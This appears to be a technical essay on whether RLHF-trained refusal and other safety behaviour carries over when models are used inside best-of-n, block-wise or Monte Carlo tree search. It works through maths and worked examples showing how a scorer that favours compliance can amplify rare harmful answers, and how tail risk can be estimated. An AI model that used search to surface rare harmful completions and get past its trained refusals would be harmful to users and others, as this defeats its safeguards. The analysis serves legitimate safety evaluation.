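# Whether RLHF alignment carries over into tree search

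## How preference training and tree search work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model. People compare answers, a second model learns from their comparisons to give answers a numerical score, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF to make models follow instructions, decline some harmful requests and write in a tone that people like. Tree search is a way of using a model after training. A search program has the model generate many partial or complete answers, scores them and keeps the best. Most safety tests examine one or a few answers per request, but a search picks one answer from many, so behaviour seen in the tests may not appear in the search.

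If a model refuses a particular harmful request 99 times in 100 and a program draws 200 answers to it, the chance that at least one answer complies is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With the same language model, the answer the user receives then depends on the scorer. If the scorer ranks refusals highest, the user gets a refusal unless all 200 answers comply, which practically never happens, so the system is safer than the model alone. A scorer that ranks any compliant answer above any refusal gives the user a harmful answer about 87% of the time.

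Real models have such tails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the training). When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, a judge model rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, it rated at least one answer harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judging errors may account for some of this, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure under the same judge suggests that errors are rarer than that.

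The 99% in the example is a rate for a single request, whereas published refusal rates are usually averages over many requests, and the two can differ greatly. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports 25 answers to each of 313 requests from a Qwen model with a basic safety prompt. Only 46 of the 7,825 answers failed, and all 46 came from six requests. The model failed about 31% of the time on those six, so a search would need only a few samples to find a harmful answer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at varying random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Unstable requests also tend to be ambiguous. Labels varied most for requests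 for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work adapts. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairwise comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a prompt and a finished answer instead of next-word probabilities.

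The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, links the comparisons to the numbers. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden strength r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap in strength:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. Only gaps count, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change P. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this in general form. The score therefore ranks answers to one prompt, but it has no natural zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. A search that takes the top-ranked candidate will return one even when every candidate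 is bad.

The score also reflects what the labellers attended to. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The team prioritised helpfulness to the user when it collected training data, even for potentially harmful requests, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on that data could well score a useful answer to a harmful request above a refusal.

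In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The literature calls this model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over next tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) and hence over whole answers. Reward alone would be a poor target, because it pulls the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little; the name for the resulting damage is over-optimisation. The objective therefore charges for drift:

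average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference policy is normally the fine-tuned model that this step starts from. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that are improbable under the reference. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

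This objective has an exact solution:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the distribution above maximizes the objective.

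Under this formula, training multiplies the odds of a higher-reward answer over a lower-reward one. If the reference policy refuses a request half the time, and refusals score higher than compliance by 4.6 × β, the trained policy refuses 99 times in 100. Any answer the reference policy could give keeps some probability as long as its reward is finite, so the formula leads us to expect a long, thin tail of unlikely answers. It does not predict the numbers that Angell and colleagues found, because real training only approximates the optimum.

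The algorithm most closely associated with this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples answers from the current policy, scores each with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty token by token, and raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected. The expected result comes from a value model, another network trained alongside the policy to predict from an unfinished answer the reward that the policy will end up with. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most developers deploy the policy but discard the value model or never release it. Yet the value model has been trained to judge incomplete text, which is what a search needs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores on unfinished text already work as value estimates. Using one frozen network as both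 reward model and value model cut the peak memory of PPO training by 27%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x), which is very hard to compute, is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. DPO produces a policy and an implicit reward (β times the log ratio), but no value model. Search over a DPO-trained model therefore needs either that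 ratio or a separate scorer.

Preference training is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a continually revised textbook, places it between fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

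### What can score a candidate

A search can use several kinds of evaluator, and they differ in when they can give a score and in what the score means.

| Evaluator | What it scores | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A finished answer | Human choices between answers |
| Outcome reward model | A finished answer, with a running estimate at each token | Labels for right and wrong final answers |
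| Process reward model (PRM) | Each step of a piece of reasoning | Labels for correct, neutral and incorrect steps |
| Value model | An unfinished answer | Rewards that the policy's own answers went on to earn |
| Language model as judge | Whatever its instructions describe | A written prompt, often with no further training |

Lambert warns that the boundaries between these models blur in practice, but two distinctions matter for search. A PRM's labels indicate whether a step is correct, but a correct step may not help solve the problem. A value model predicts the results of one policy, so its predictions become outdated when that policy changes.

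### From best-of-n to Monte Carlo tree search

Best-of-n is the simplest search method. A program samples n complete answers independently, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. It selects only once, after the answers are complete, so an ordinary reward model can do the scoring.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers as it generates. In each round, it extends every partial answer in several ways, scores all the extensions and keeps only the best few. In Tree-of-Thoughts, a well-known variant, a language model both proposes the next reasoning steps and grades them.

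Block-wise best-of-n lies between these two. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) sample K continuations of M tokens each, keep the one with the highest predicted final reward, and repeat until the answer ends. A user can start reading after one block instead of waiting for K whole answers. The method also matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. They also describe a version that multiplies each next-token probability by exp(λ × value) instead of selecting among candidates. This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with λ in place of 1/β, but it is applied one token at a time without changing the model's weights.

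Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from computer Go. Its use on text drops the opponent, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, explain, and looks for one good sequence of moves. The version of Liu and colleagues builds a tree in which every node is a piece of text and every branch adds a token. One of their tasks is to continue the words "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The likeliest next token under the PPO policy is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. Before it commits to a token, the program runs many simulations, each in four stages:

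1. **Select.** The program walks down from the prompt. At each node it takes the branch with the best mix of high estimated value, high policy probability and few earlier visits (the PUCT formula sets the mix), until it reaches an unexplored node.
2. **Expand.** The policy supplies next-token probabilities for that node, and the program attaches the likeliest tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model scores the text so far. If the answer is already complete, the program uses the final reward instead.
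4. **Back up.** The program carries the score back to the root and updates the visit count and average value of each node on the path.

After the last simulation, the program chooses a token according to how often it visited each branch, then builds a new tree for the next token. In the example, "person" gets the most visits, and the sentence turns out positive. At the third stage, classic MCTS uses a rollout instead of a value model. The policy completes the answer, and the search uses the reward for the completed answer.

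A branch can be a single token or a longer piece of text. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, used whole sentences for school mathematics, in trees at most 6 branches wide and 8 levels deep. For a preference task they used tokens, in trees up to 50 wide and 64 deep. In that task, a small GPT-2 policy earned an average reward of 0.32 when it always took its most likely token. Following the learned value model greedily lowered the reward to −1.30, while MCTS with the same policy and value model raised it to 2.22. These scores come from a reward function, not human judges, but they show that the same value model can lower the reward under one search method and raise it under another.

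### Where preference training enters a search

Preference training can affect a tree search's proposals, its scores for unfinished answers, and its final choice. When Liu and colleagues apply their method to a chatbot meant to be helpful and harmless, preference training affects all three, because the PPO policy proposes tokens, the PPO value model scores partial replies, and the reward model scores complete ones.

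*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers apply MCTS to mathematics, code, agents that plan in interactive environments, question answering over retrieved documents, and problems that combine text with images. They also use it to generate training data. The survey finds that search helps most where something can reliably check the result, such as a unit test or a numeric checker, with typical gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding. On open-ended writing, it usually adds little to a good ordinary decoding method. So where tree search works best, the evaluator tends to measure correctness, and human preferences about harm or tone affect only which candidates the model proposes. In a coding search scored by unit tests, for example, a refusal would fail every test, so a single compliant program among the candidates would beat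 any number of refusals.

A property of the policy *carries over* if it appears both in single samples and in the answer the search returns. Testing this requires measuring the property in both, on the same prompts. A rise in reward during search cannot replace this test, because the search selects for reward.

The four properties at stake are refusal, toxicity, honesty and style, and some are easier to measure than others. Refusal is the easiest, because a judge can label an answer as refusing or complying, though partial answers are harder to classify. Toxicity can be tested with standard prompt collections such as RealToxicityPrompts. Honesty is harder to measure because it depends on whether a model's statements match what it takes to be true, which nobody can tell from the text. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead, by checking for invented facts in tasks that supply their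 own source material and by using TruthfulQA, a question set designed for that purpose. Style covers tone, length and format, and Lambert regards it as a large part of what preference training changes.

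## How far choosing among samples can move a model from its trained behaviour

Best-of-n can return only an answer that the policy has sampled. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer with probability e, then, as in the opening example, the probability of that kind of answer after selection is at most 1 − (1 − e)^n, however badly the scorer errs. This limit is never more than n × e. It applies to a single text or to a whole class of texts, such as every answer that complies with a harmful request.

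### Which answer wins

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the full distribution, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only when all n samples do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases in which all n score strictly lower leaves

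P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the policy's probability of y. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the probability that best-of-n sampling returns y as that probability times two factors. One is F(y)^(n−1), which never exceeds 1 and shrinks fast for low-ranking answers. The other lies between 1 and n. When each individual answer is very improbable, as with long answers, the product of the two factors is close to n × q^(n−1), where q is the share of the policy's answers that score below y. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives this form for continuous distributions. At n = 100, the best answer becomes 100 times as likely, an answer at about the 95.5th percentile keeps roughly the same probability, and the median answer is almost never chosen.

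Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. In the RLHF solution, the odds of an answer grow with exp(r/β), so one extremely high reward given by mistake can move the policy very far. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n solves the same objective exactly if β is 1/(n−1) and the reward is, apart from a small correction, the logarithm of F(y), the probability that a sample from the original model scores no higher than y. That logarithm cannot exceed zero, so a mistaken score can at most give an answer the top rank. They conjecture that this kind of reward is harder to exploit.

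If a policy gives a certain kind of answer with probability e, a scorer that always ranks such answers last cuts the probability of returning one to e^n, the chance that all n samples are of that kind. For e = 1% and n = 4, selection can leave the probability anywhere from one in a hundred million to 3.9%, the value when the scorer always ranks such answers first. The scorer determines the direction of the shift, within limits set by the policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that best-of-n raises the average reward of even the worst-scoring fraction of answers, and on that ground calls it safer than the original policy. But the proof measures safety by the scorer's own reward, so it holds just as well for a scorer that prefers harmful answers.

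### The KL bound

Papers on best-of-n usually report drift as a KL divergence from the reference policy, and many took that divergence to equal

log n − (n − 1)/n

The expression is derived from the samples' ranks rather than their texts. Each sample has a rank v between 0 and 1, the share of the policy's answers that score below it. The ranks of single samples are uniform on that interval, while the highest of n ranks has density n × v^(n−1). The KL divergence between the two is the integral of n v^(n−1) log(n v^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals the expression above. But this calculation treats every rank as a different answer. A real model can produce the same text many times, so many ranks correspond to one text, and merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression is an upper bound and that earlier papers were wrong to use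 it as an equality.

The bound grows slowly with n, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 3.86 at n = 128 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, using natural logarithms. The true divergence can be far lower. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. In general, the bound overshoots by at most 2n(n−1) times the chance that two independent samples are identical, so it is nearly exact for long, varied text and modest n. It fits short factual answers badly. When Beirami and colleagues tried Gemma 2 9B on "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at about 20 samples.

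A small KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee than the n-fold cap. With no limit other than a KL divergence of 0.64, a policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to about 6%. Best-of-4 has the same KL bound but can raise it only to four in a million. Quantilizers, a method for limiting exploitation, also rely on a cap on the probability ratio. Readers can therefore infer little about rare harms from a KL figure reported for another search method unless it comes with such a cap.

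### Choosing at every block

Block-wise best-of-n chooses among n candidates at every block, and each choice can multiply the probability of a block, given the text before it, by up to n. Over K blocks, the probability of a whole answer can therefore rise by a factor of up to n^K. With four candidates and eight blocks, that limit is 65,536, compared with 4 for a single choice among four whole answers. The bound on KL divergence grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, because logarithms add. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n), whatever method scores the partial text. For eight blocks and four candidates this gives 5.1, about the same as the bound for best-of-440 over whole answers.

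If an answer is bad only when all eight of its blocks are bad, and each block is independently bad with probability 0.178, the policy produces a bad answer about once in a million samples. Best-of-4 over whole answers can raise this to about four in a million. Choosing among four candidates at each block uses the same number of tokens, 32 blocks in all. But if the scorer prefers bad blocks, each choice yields one with probability 1 − 0.822^4, or 54.3%, and the whole answer is bad with probability 0.543^8, or about 0.76%. This is about 7,500 times the original rate. The increase is smaller than 4^8, or 65,536, because four samples often include more than one bad block, so each choice makes a bad block only about three times as likely.

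The result depends heavily on what makes an answer bad. The last column of the table instead covers the case where a single bad block makes the whole answer bad and each block is bad with probability 1%.

| Method | All eight blocks must be bad | One bad block is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 in a million | 7.7% |
| Whole answers, scorer prefers bad | 4 in a million | 27.5% |
| Block by block, scorer prefers bad | 0.76% | 27.5% |
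| Whole answers, scorer ranks bad last | 1 in 10^24 | 0.0036% |
| Block by block, scorer ranks bad last | 1 in 10^24 | 0.000008% |

Choosing among samples at every block is no more dangerous than choosing among whole answers when a single slip can cause the fault, as with an insult, and with a good scorer it removes far more of these faults. It is more dangerous when a bad answer needs a long run of unlikely steps and the scorer rewards each of them.

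Real models probably do not spread the improbability of a harmful answer so evenly across blocks, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) describe an improbable token that is still among a model's ten most likely choices, and after which the model gives harmful answers. If nearly all the improbability is in the first block and the rest follow almost certainly, choosing among four samples at each block again gives a probability of about four in a million. A model trained to break off a harmful answer halfway would have a lower e, but choosing at each block could then multiply the probability of a harmful answer by a larger factor.

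*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that choosing in stages selects more strongly for the same number of tokens. The method starts 128 partial answers, keeps the best 32, samples four continuations of each, and repeats until it has four layers. By the same reasoning as above, it can multiply the probability of an answer by up to 128 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 8,192, compared with 128 for best-of-128. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of best-of-128 in roughly 60–65% of comparisons on most of the datasets. Staging may not explain all of that gain, because TreeBoN prunes with the implicit reward of a DPO model while best-of-128 uses an ordinary reward model. But adding layers with the scorer held fixed did raise the win rate. With eight starting samples and 6.3% of the computation, TreeBoN won 55% of the time, though with 100 prompts and three random seeds,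 chance could explain a margin that small.

These caps all depend on the search sampling its candidates at random. Liu and colleagues' MCTS instead adds the most likely tokens to each node as branches and can visit any of them, so an n-fold cap does not apply to it.

### Why a narrower model moves less

Preference training tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, as the RLHF solution predicts. Suppose a policy uses two wordings equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, about 58, so the policy then uses the first wording 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves the general two-answer case and notes that the lost variety may be harmless, as with a choice between synonyms. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in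 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy (randomness) of a model's answers fell continuously during RLHF.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, as the exponential of the average entropy per token. Models after instruction and preference training had factors two to five times lower than their base models, and near the start of an answer the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a factor of 12 corresponds to about 250,000 equally likely openings and a factor of 1.2 to about two and a half. A search that draws 100 openings from a model with the lower factor will mostly repeat the same few.

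Much of the narrowing comes before preference training. In one public set of checkpoints, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers cut the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO or PPO then cut it only to 2.17. In OLMo-2, fine-tuning caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO did at 13 billion (25.6%, against 14.9% for fine-tuning). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the later Olmo 3 through two versions of its training, with 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The finished models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. In the version trained to reason at length, fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO only another 4%, while in the ordinary chat version fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. Wording did not narrow in the same way. On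 story prompts, the reasoning version told more similar stories than the base model but used more varied phrases, so a search can produce candidates that are worded differently but give it little to choose between.

Selection can improve a model less when its single samples are already good. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% correctly with one attempt and the reasoning version answered 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every model had at least one correct answer for 94–97% of problems. Perfect selection among 16 answers could thus add about 40 points to the base model's score and at most 4 to the reasoning version's. Beirami and colleagues show a similar limit for preferences. If the scorer that picks the answer also judges the comparison, best-of-n beats a single sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. If the policy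 already gives its top-scoring answer half the time, the win rate cannot pass 75% at any n.

Lower variety does not always mean fewer useful candidates, since some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct ones than base models did, although their valid outputs also contained more duplicates. Karouzos and colleagues also separated the loss of mistakes from the loss of variety among correct answers. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety also appeared among correct answers, compared with 38% on the coding test MBPP.

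Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also makes a model's outputs less varied, and the harm appears at large n. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained this way eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. The loss of variety also spread from questions the model had solved to questions it had not. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid that takes only selected tokens from the trained model. The hybrid nearly matched the trained model on single attempts (18.98% against 19.77%) and overtook it at 256 attempts, though the experiment does not establish that variety was the cause.

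Tree searches that branch late may also lose accuracy. Yang and colleagues took answers from a reasoning model, cut them at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell substantially at both points, and they recommend branching early. The result is puzzling, because new endings sampled from random prefixes under unchanged settings should be right as often, on average, as the originals. The drop must come from a difference in how they chose the prefixes or sampled the endings.

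A narrow model also drifts more slowly under selection, as the two-answer example showed, but slow average drift can hide a rare, high-scoring answer. Beirami and colleagues plot a model with five possible answers, in which the top-scoring one has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest. The KL divergence levels off after a few samples. Around n = 10,000, the search begins to find the rare answer, and the divergence climbs again towards log 10,000, or 9.2. If that answer were harmful, tests at n = 100 would give almost no warning.

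### Estimating the small probability

The caps are useful in practice only if e is known for the model at hand, and plain sampling measures e poorly when it is small. Nazeri and colleagues apply the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown probability. If m samples contain no harmful answer, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/m), roughly 3.7/m, and the lower limit is zero. After a thousand clean samples, e could therefore still be as high as 0.37%. At that rate, best-of-200 with a scorer that prefers harm could return a harmful answer 52% of the time. Bringing the upper limit for best-of-200 below 1% would take about 73,000 clean samples for that one prompt. Doing the same for a search with four candidates at each of eight blocks, where the general cap is 65,536 × e, would take about 24 million.

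Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They build an unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers, by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector is computed from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless text. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, which makes the average an unbiased estimate of e. They searched automatically for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates, including how strongly to steer and after how many tokens to switch back to the original model. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimate is not a guaranteed limit, because if the unsafe version rarely produces some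 kind of harm that the original model is capable of, a run of 500 samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Nazeri and colleagues obtain a guaranteed lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers. Their program repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful text. When a partial answer counts as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. The counted branches do not overlap, and every continuation of a harmful beginning also counts as harmful, so the total can never exceed the true probability, e. On one request for the ingredients of an explosive, sampling from Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful, so e could be anywhere between zero and 5.2%. With the same budget, the tree search proved that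 e was at least 4 in 10 million. That is still five orders of magnitude below the upper limit from sampling, and the test for harm was crude, since it only checked for words from a short list. A lower bound can prove that a model misses a safety target, but proving that it meets one requires an upper bound.

Any such figure also depends on the sampling temperature. For one model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. A developer who raises the temperature to give a search more variety should therefore measure e again at the new setting. The wording of the request matters at least as much. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request without adversarial intent could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict average and worst-case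 risk on unseen requests from estimates on a test set. Even an accurate forecast describes only the policy without search, and best-of-n can multiply the predicted risk by up to n.

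## How Monte Carlo tree search weighs the trained policy against the evaluator

The n-fold caps do not apply to Monte Carlo tree search, which is tied to the trained policy mainly by the rule that chooses which branch each simulation follows. This rule combines the policy's probabilities with the evaluator's scores, and the scores count for more as simulations accumulate.

### The PUCT rule

At each node, the program follows the branch a for which this sum is highest:

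Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the current estimate of the reward from branch a, the average of the evaluator's scores for the texts visited below it. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gives to a before any search. N is the number of simulations that have chosen a branch at this node, and n(a) is the number that chose a. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for branches that the policy favours, drops each time the program takes the branch, and slowly grows while the program takes others.

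The constant c sets the size of the bonus relative to Q. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving c, so the influence of the policy depends on the scale of the evaluator's scores. Weichart (2025) notes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the rule became standard through AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, but that the rule's designers apparently found it by experiment and never published a full derivation.

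### What the visit counts approximate

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out afterwards what the rule computes. They give each of the A branches at a node one extra visit, to avoid dividing by zero, so that the share of visits going to branch a is

π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N)

The bonus in the PUCT rule then equals λ_N × P(a) / π(a), where

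λ_N = c√N / (A + N)

They show that each simulation goes to the branch where an extra visit most increases

average value under π − λ_N × KL(P ‖ π)

The visit shares therefore track the policy that maximises this objective, which is

π(a) = λ_N × P(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here α is the number that makes the shares sum to one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) derives the formula from the slope of the objective with respect to π(a). This slope is Q(a) + λ_N × P(a)/π(a), which is the PUCT score of branch a. At the maximum all the slopes must be equal, since otherwise moving some share from a low-scoring branch to a high-scoring one would increase the objective. Setting every score to α and solving for π(a) gives the formula.

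Like the RLHF objective, this one is a reward minus a KL penalty, but it differs in two ways. First, the weight λ_N is not constant but shrinks roughly as c/√N once N is well above A, so a long enough search follows the evaluator almost entirely. Second, the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction. RLHF averages over the new policy's actions, which penalizes doing often what the reference does rarely, whereas the search objective averages over the old policy's actions and mainly penalizes abandoning its usual choices.

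### A worked example

Suppose that a policy begins its reply to some request with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. The evaluator mistakenly gives refusal a value of 0.5 and compliance 0.8, and c is 1. Writing x for α − 0.8, the two shares sum to one when

x² + (0.3 − λ_N)x − 0.003λ_N = 0

At 10 simulations, λ_N is √10/12, or 0.264, and x is 0.0153. The share of compliance is then 0.01 × 0.264 / 0.0153, or about 17%. The last column of the table gives the share under an RLHF-style penalty of the same weight, calculated using P(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ_N).

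| Simulations | λ_N | Compliance, search objective | Compliance, RLHF-style penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 17% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 68% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 97% | over 99.9% |

At small budgets, the direction of the penalty strongly affects a rare action. A program that commits to the most-visited branch would switch from refusal to compliance at around 40 simulations. Refusal's share never reaches zero, because it falls in proportion to 1/√N. If the evaluator instead valued refusal above compliance, compliance's share would fall from 1% to 0.47% at 10 simulations and 0.03% at 10,000.

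The example assumes that both values are fixed and known from the start, but a real program has to visit compliance to learn that it scores 0.8. Liu and colleagues start every untried branch at the value of its parent node. If that value is 0.5 here, the two branches are tied, and PUCT does not try compliance until refusal has had about 99 visits, whatever the value of c. With the more usual starting value of zero, the first visit to compliance would take about 2,700 simulations.

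Language models rarely get that many simulations. Liu and colleagues ran at most 50 per token, and Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 rollouts and a high c as typical for autonomous agents. At such budgets, the search in the example would still choose the refusal because the program never scores compliance. A high c helps preserve the refusal even when the values are known. At 50 simulations, compliance gets 55% of the search policy with c = 1 but 1.8% with c = 5.

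The values also change as the tree grows. Frankston and Howard describe a small game in which going left ends with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. For a policy that chooses at random, going right is worth −0.5 on average. After 500 simulations below that branch, their version of the search values it at 1.98 and gives it a probability of 98.4% in the final policy. The value of a branch comes to reflect the best continuations the search has found, rather than what the policy would usually choose. In text, an opening that normally leads to a refusal could gain a high value because the search has found a rare continuation that complies.

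The formula is also only a rough guide when simulations are few. If the target policy stays constant, the visit shares differ from it by at most (A − 1)/(A + N). For 50 branches and 50 simulations, that bound is 0.49, which is too loose to guarantee much. The weight λ_N has also not begun to fall by then, because it rises until N equals A. Grill and colleagues suggest using the exact solution instead of the counts. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the exact solution did much better than the counts at 5 simulations per move, and the two reached similar scores from about 24. The exact solution responds immediately to a newly found high score, and would do so even if the score were mistaken.

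### Limits that more simulations do not remove

In Liu and colleagues' system, each new node gets branches only for the k tokens that the policy ranks highest, so the search cannot select any other token there, whatever the scores or the number of simulations. This limit constrains whole answers only weakly. With k = 50, there are about 312 million possible five-token sequences, and a very improbable answer can consist of tokens that each rank in the top 50. The dangerous token that Nazeri and colleagues describe was among the model's ten most likely. The limit can also prevent a refusal from starting at a given point, if none of the tokens that could begin one are in the top k.

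Developers can weaken the prior without changing the list. Liu and colleagues apply an expansion temperature, which raises each prior probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 2, the 99% and 1% in the example become 91% and 9%, and an untried branch with the same starting value gets its first visit after about 10 simulations instead of 100. When they steered text towards positive sentiment with 10 simulations per token, raising this temperature from 1 to 2 increased the success rate from 67% to 84%. The text also became slightly less fluent, as measured by another language model. The same change would help a search find a high-scoring answer that preference training had made rare.

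Other designs restrict the branches differently. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) samples them from the model instead of taking the top k. With eight samples, a continuation with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing, so repeated searches sometimes include options that a short fixed list would always exclude. *PriorZero* (2026), a method for agents, uses the language model's prior only at the root. Below the root, a separate model of the environment supplies both the priors and the simulated outcomes, so the language model's training has no direct influence there.

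Liu and colleagues also tie the values to the reference policy. Their Q(a) includes the per-token KL penalty from PPO training, −β log(policy/reference), which does not shrink as simulations accumulate. During search, this term lowers the value of tokens that preference training made more likely and raises the value of tokens that it made less likely. Suppose the reference policy complied half the time and the trained policy complies 1% of the time. With β = 0.15, the figure from their sentiment and toxicity experiments, the term adds 0.59 to the value of complying and subtracts 0.10 from the value of refusing.

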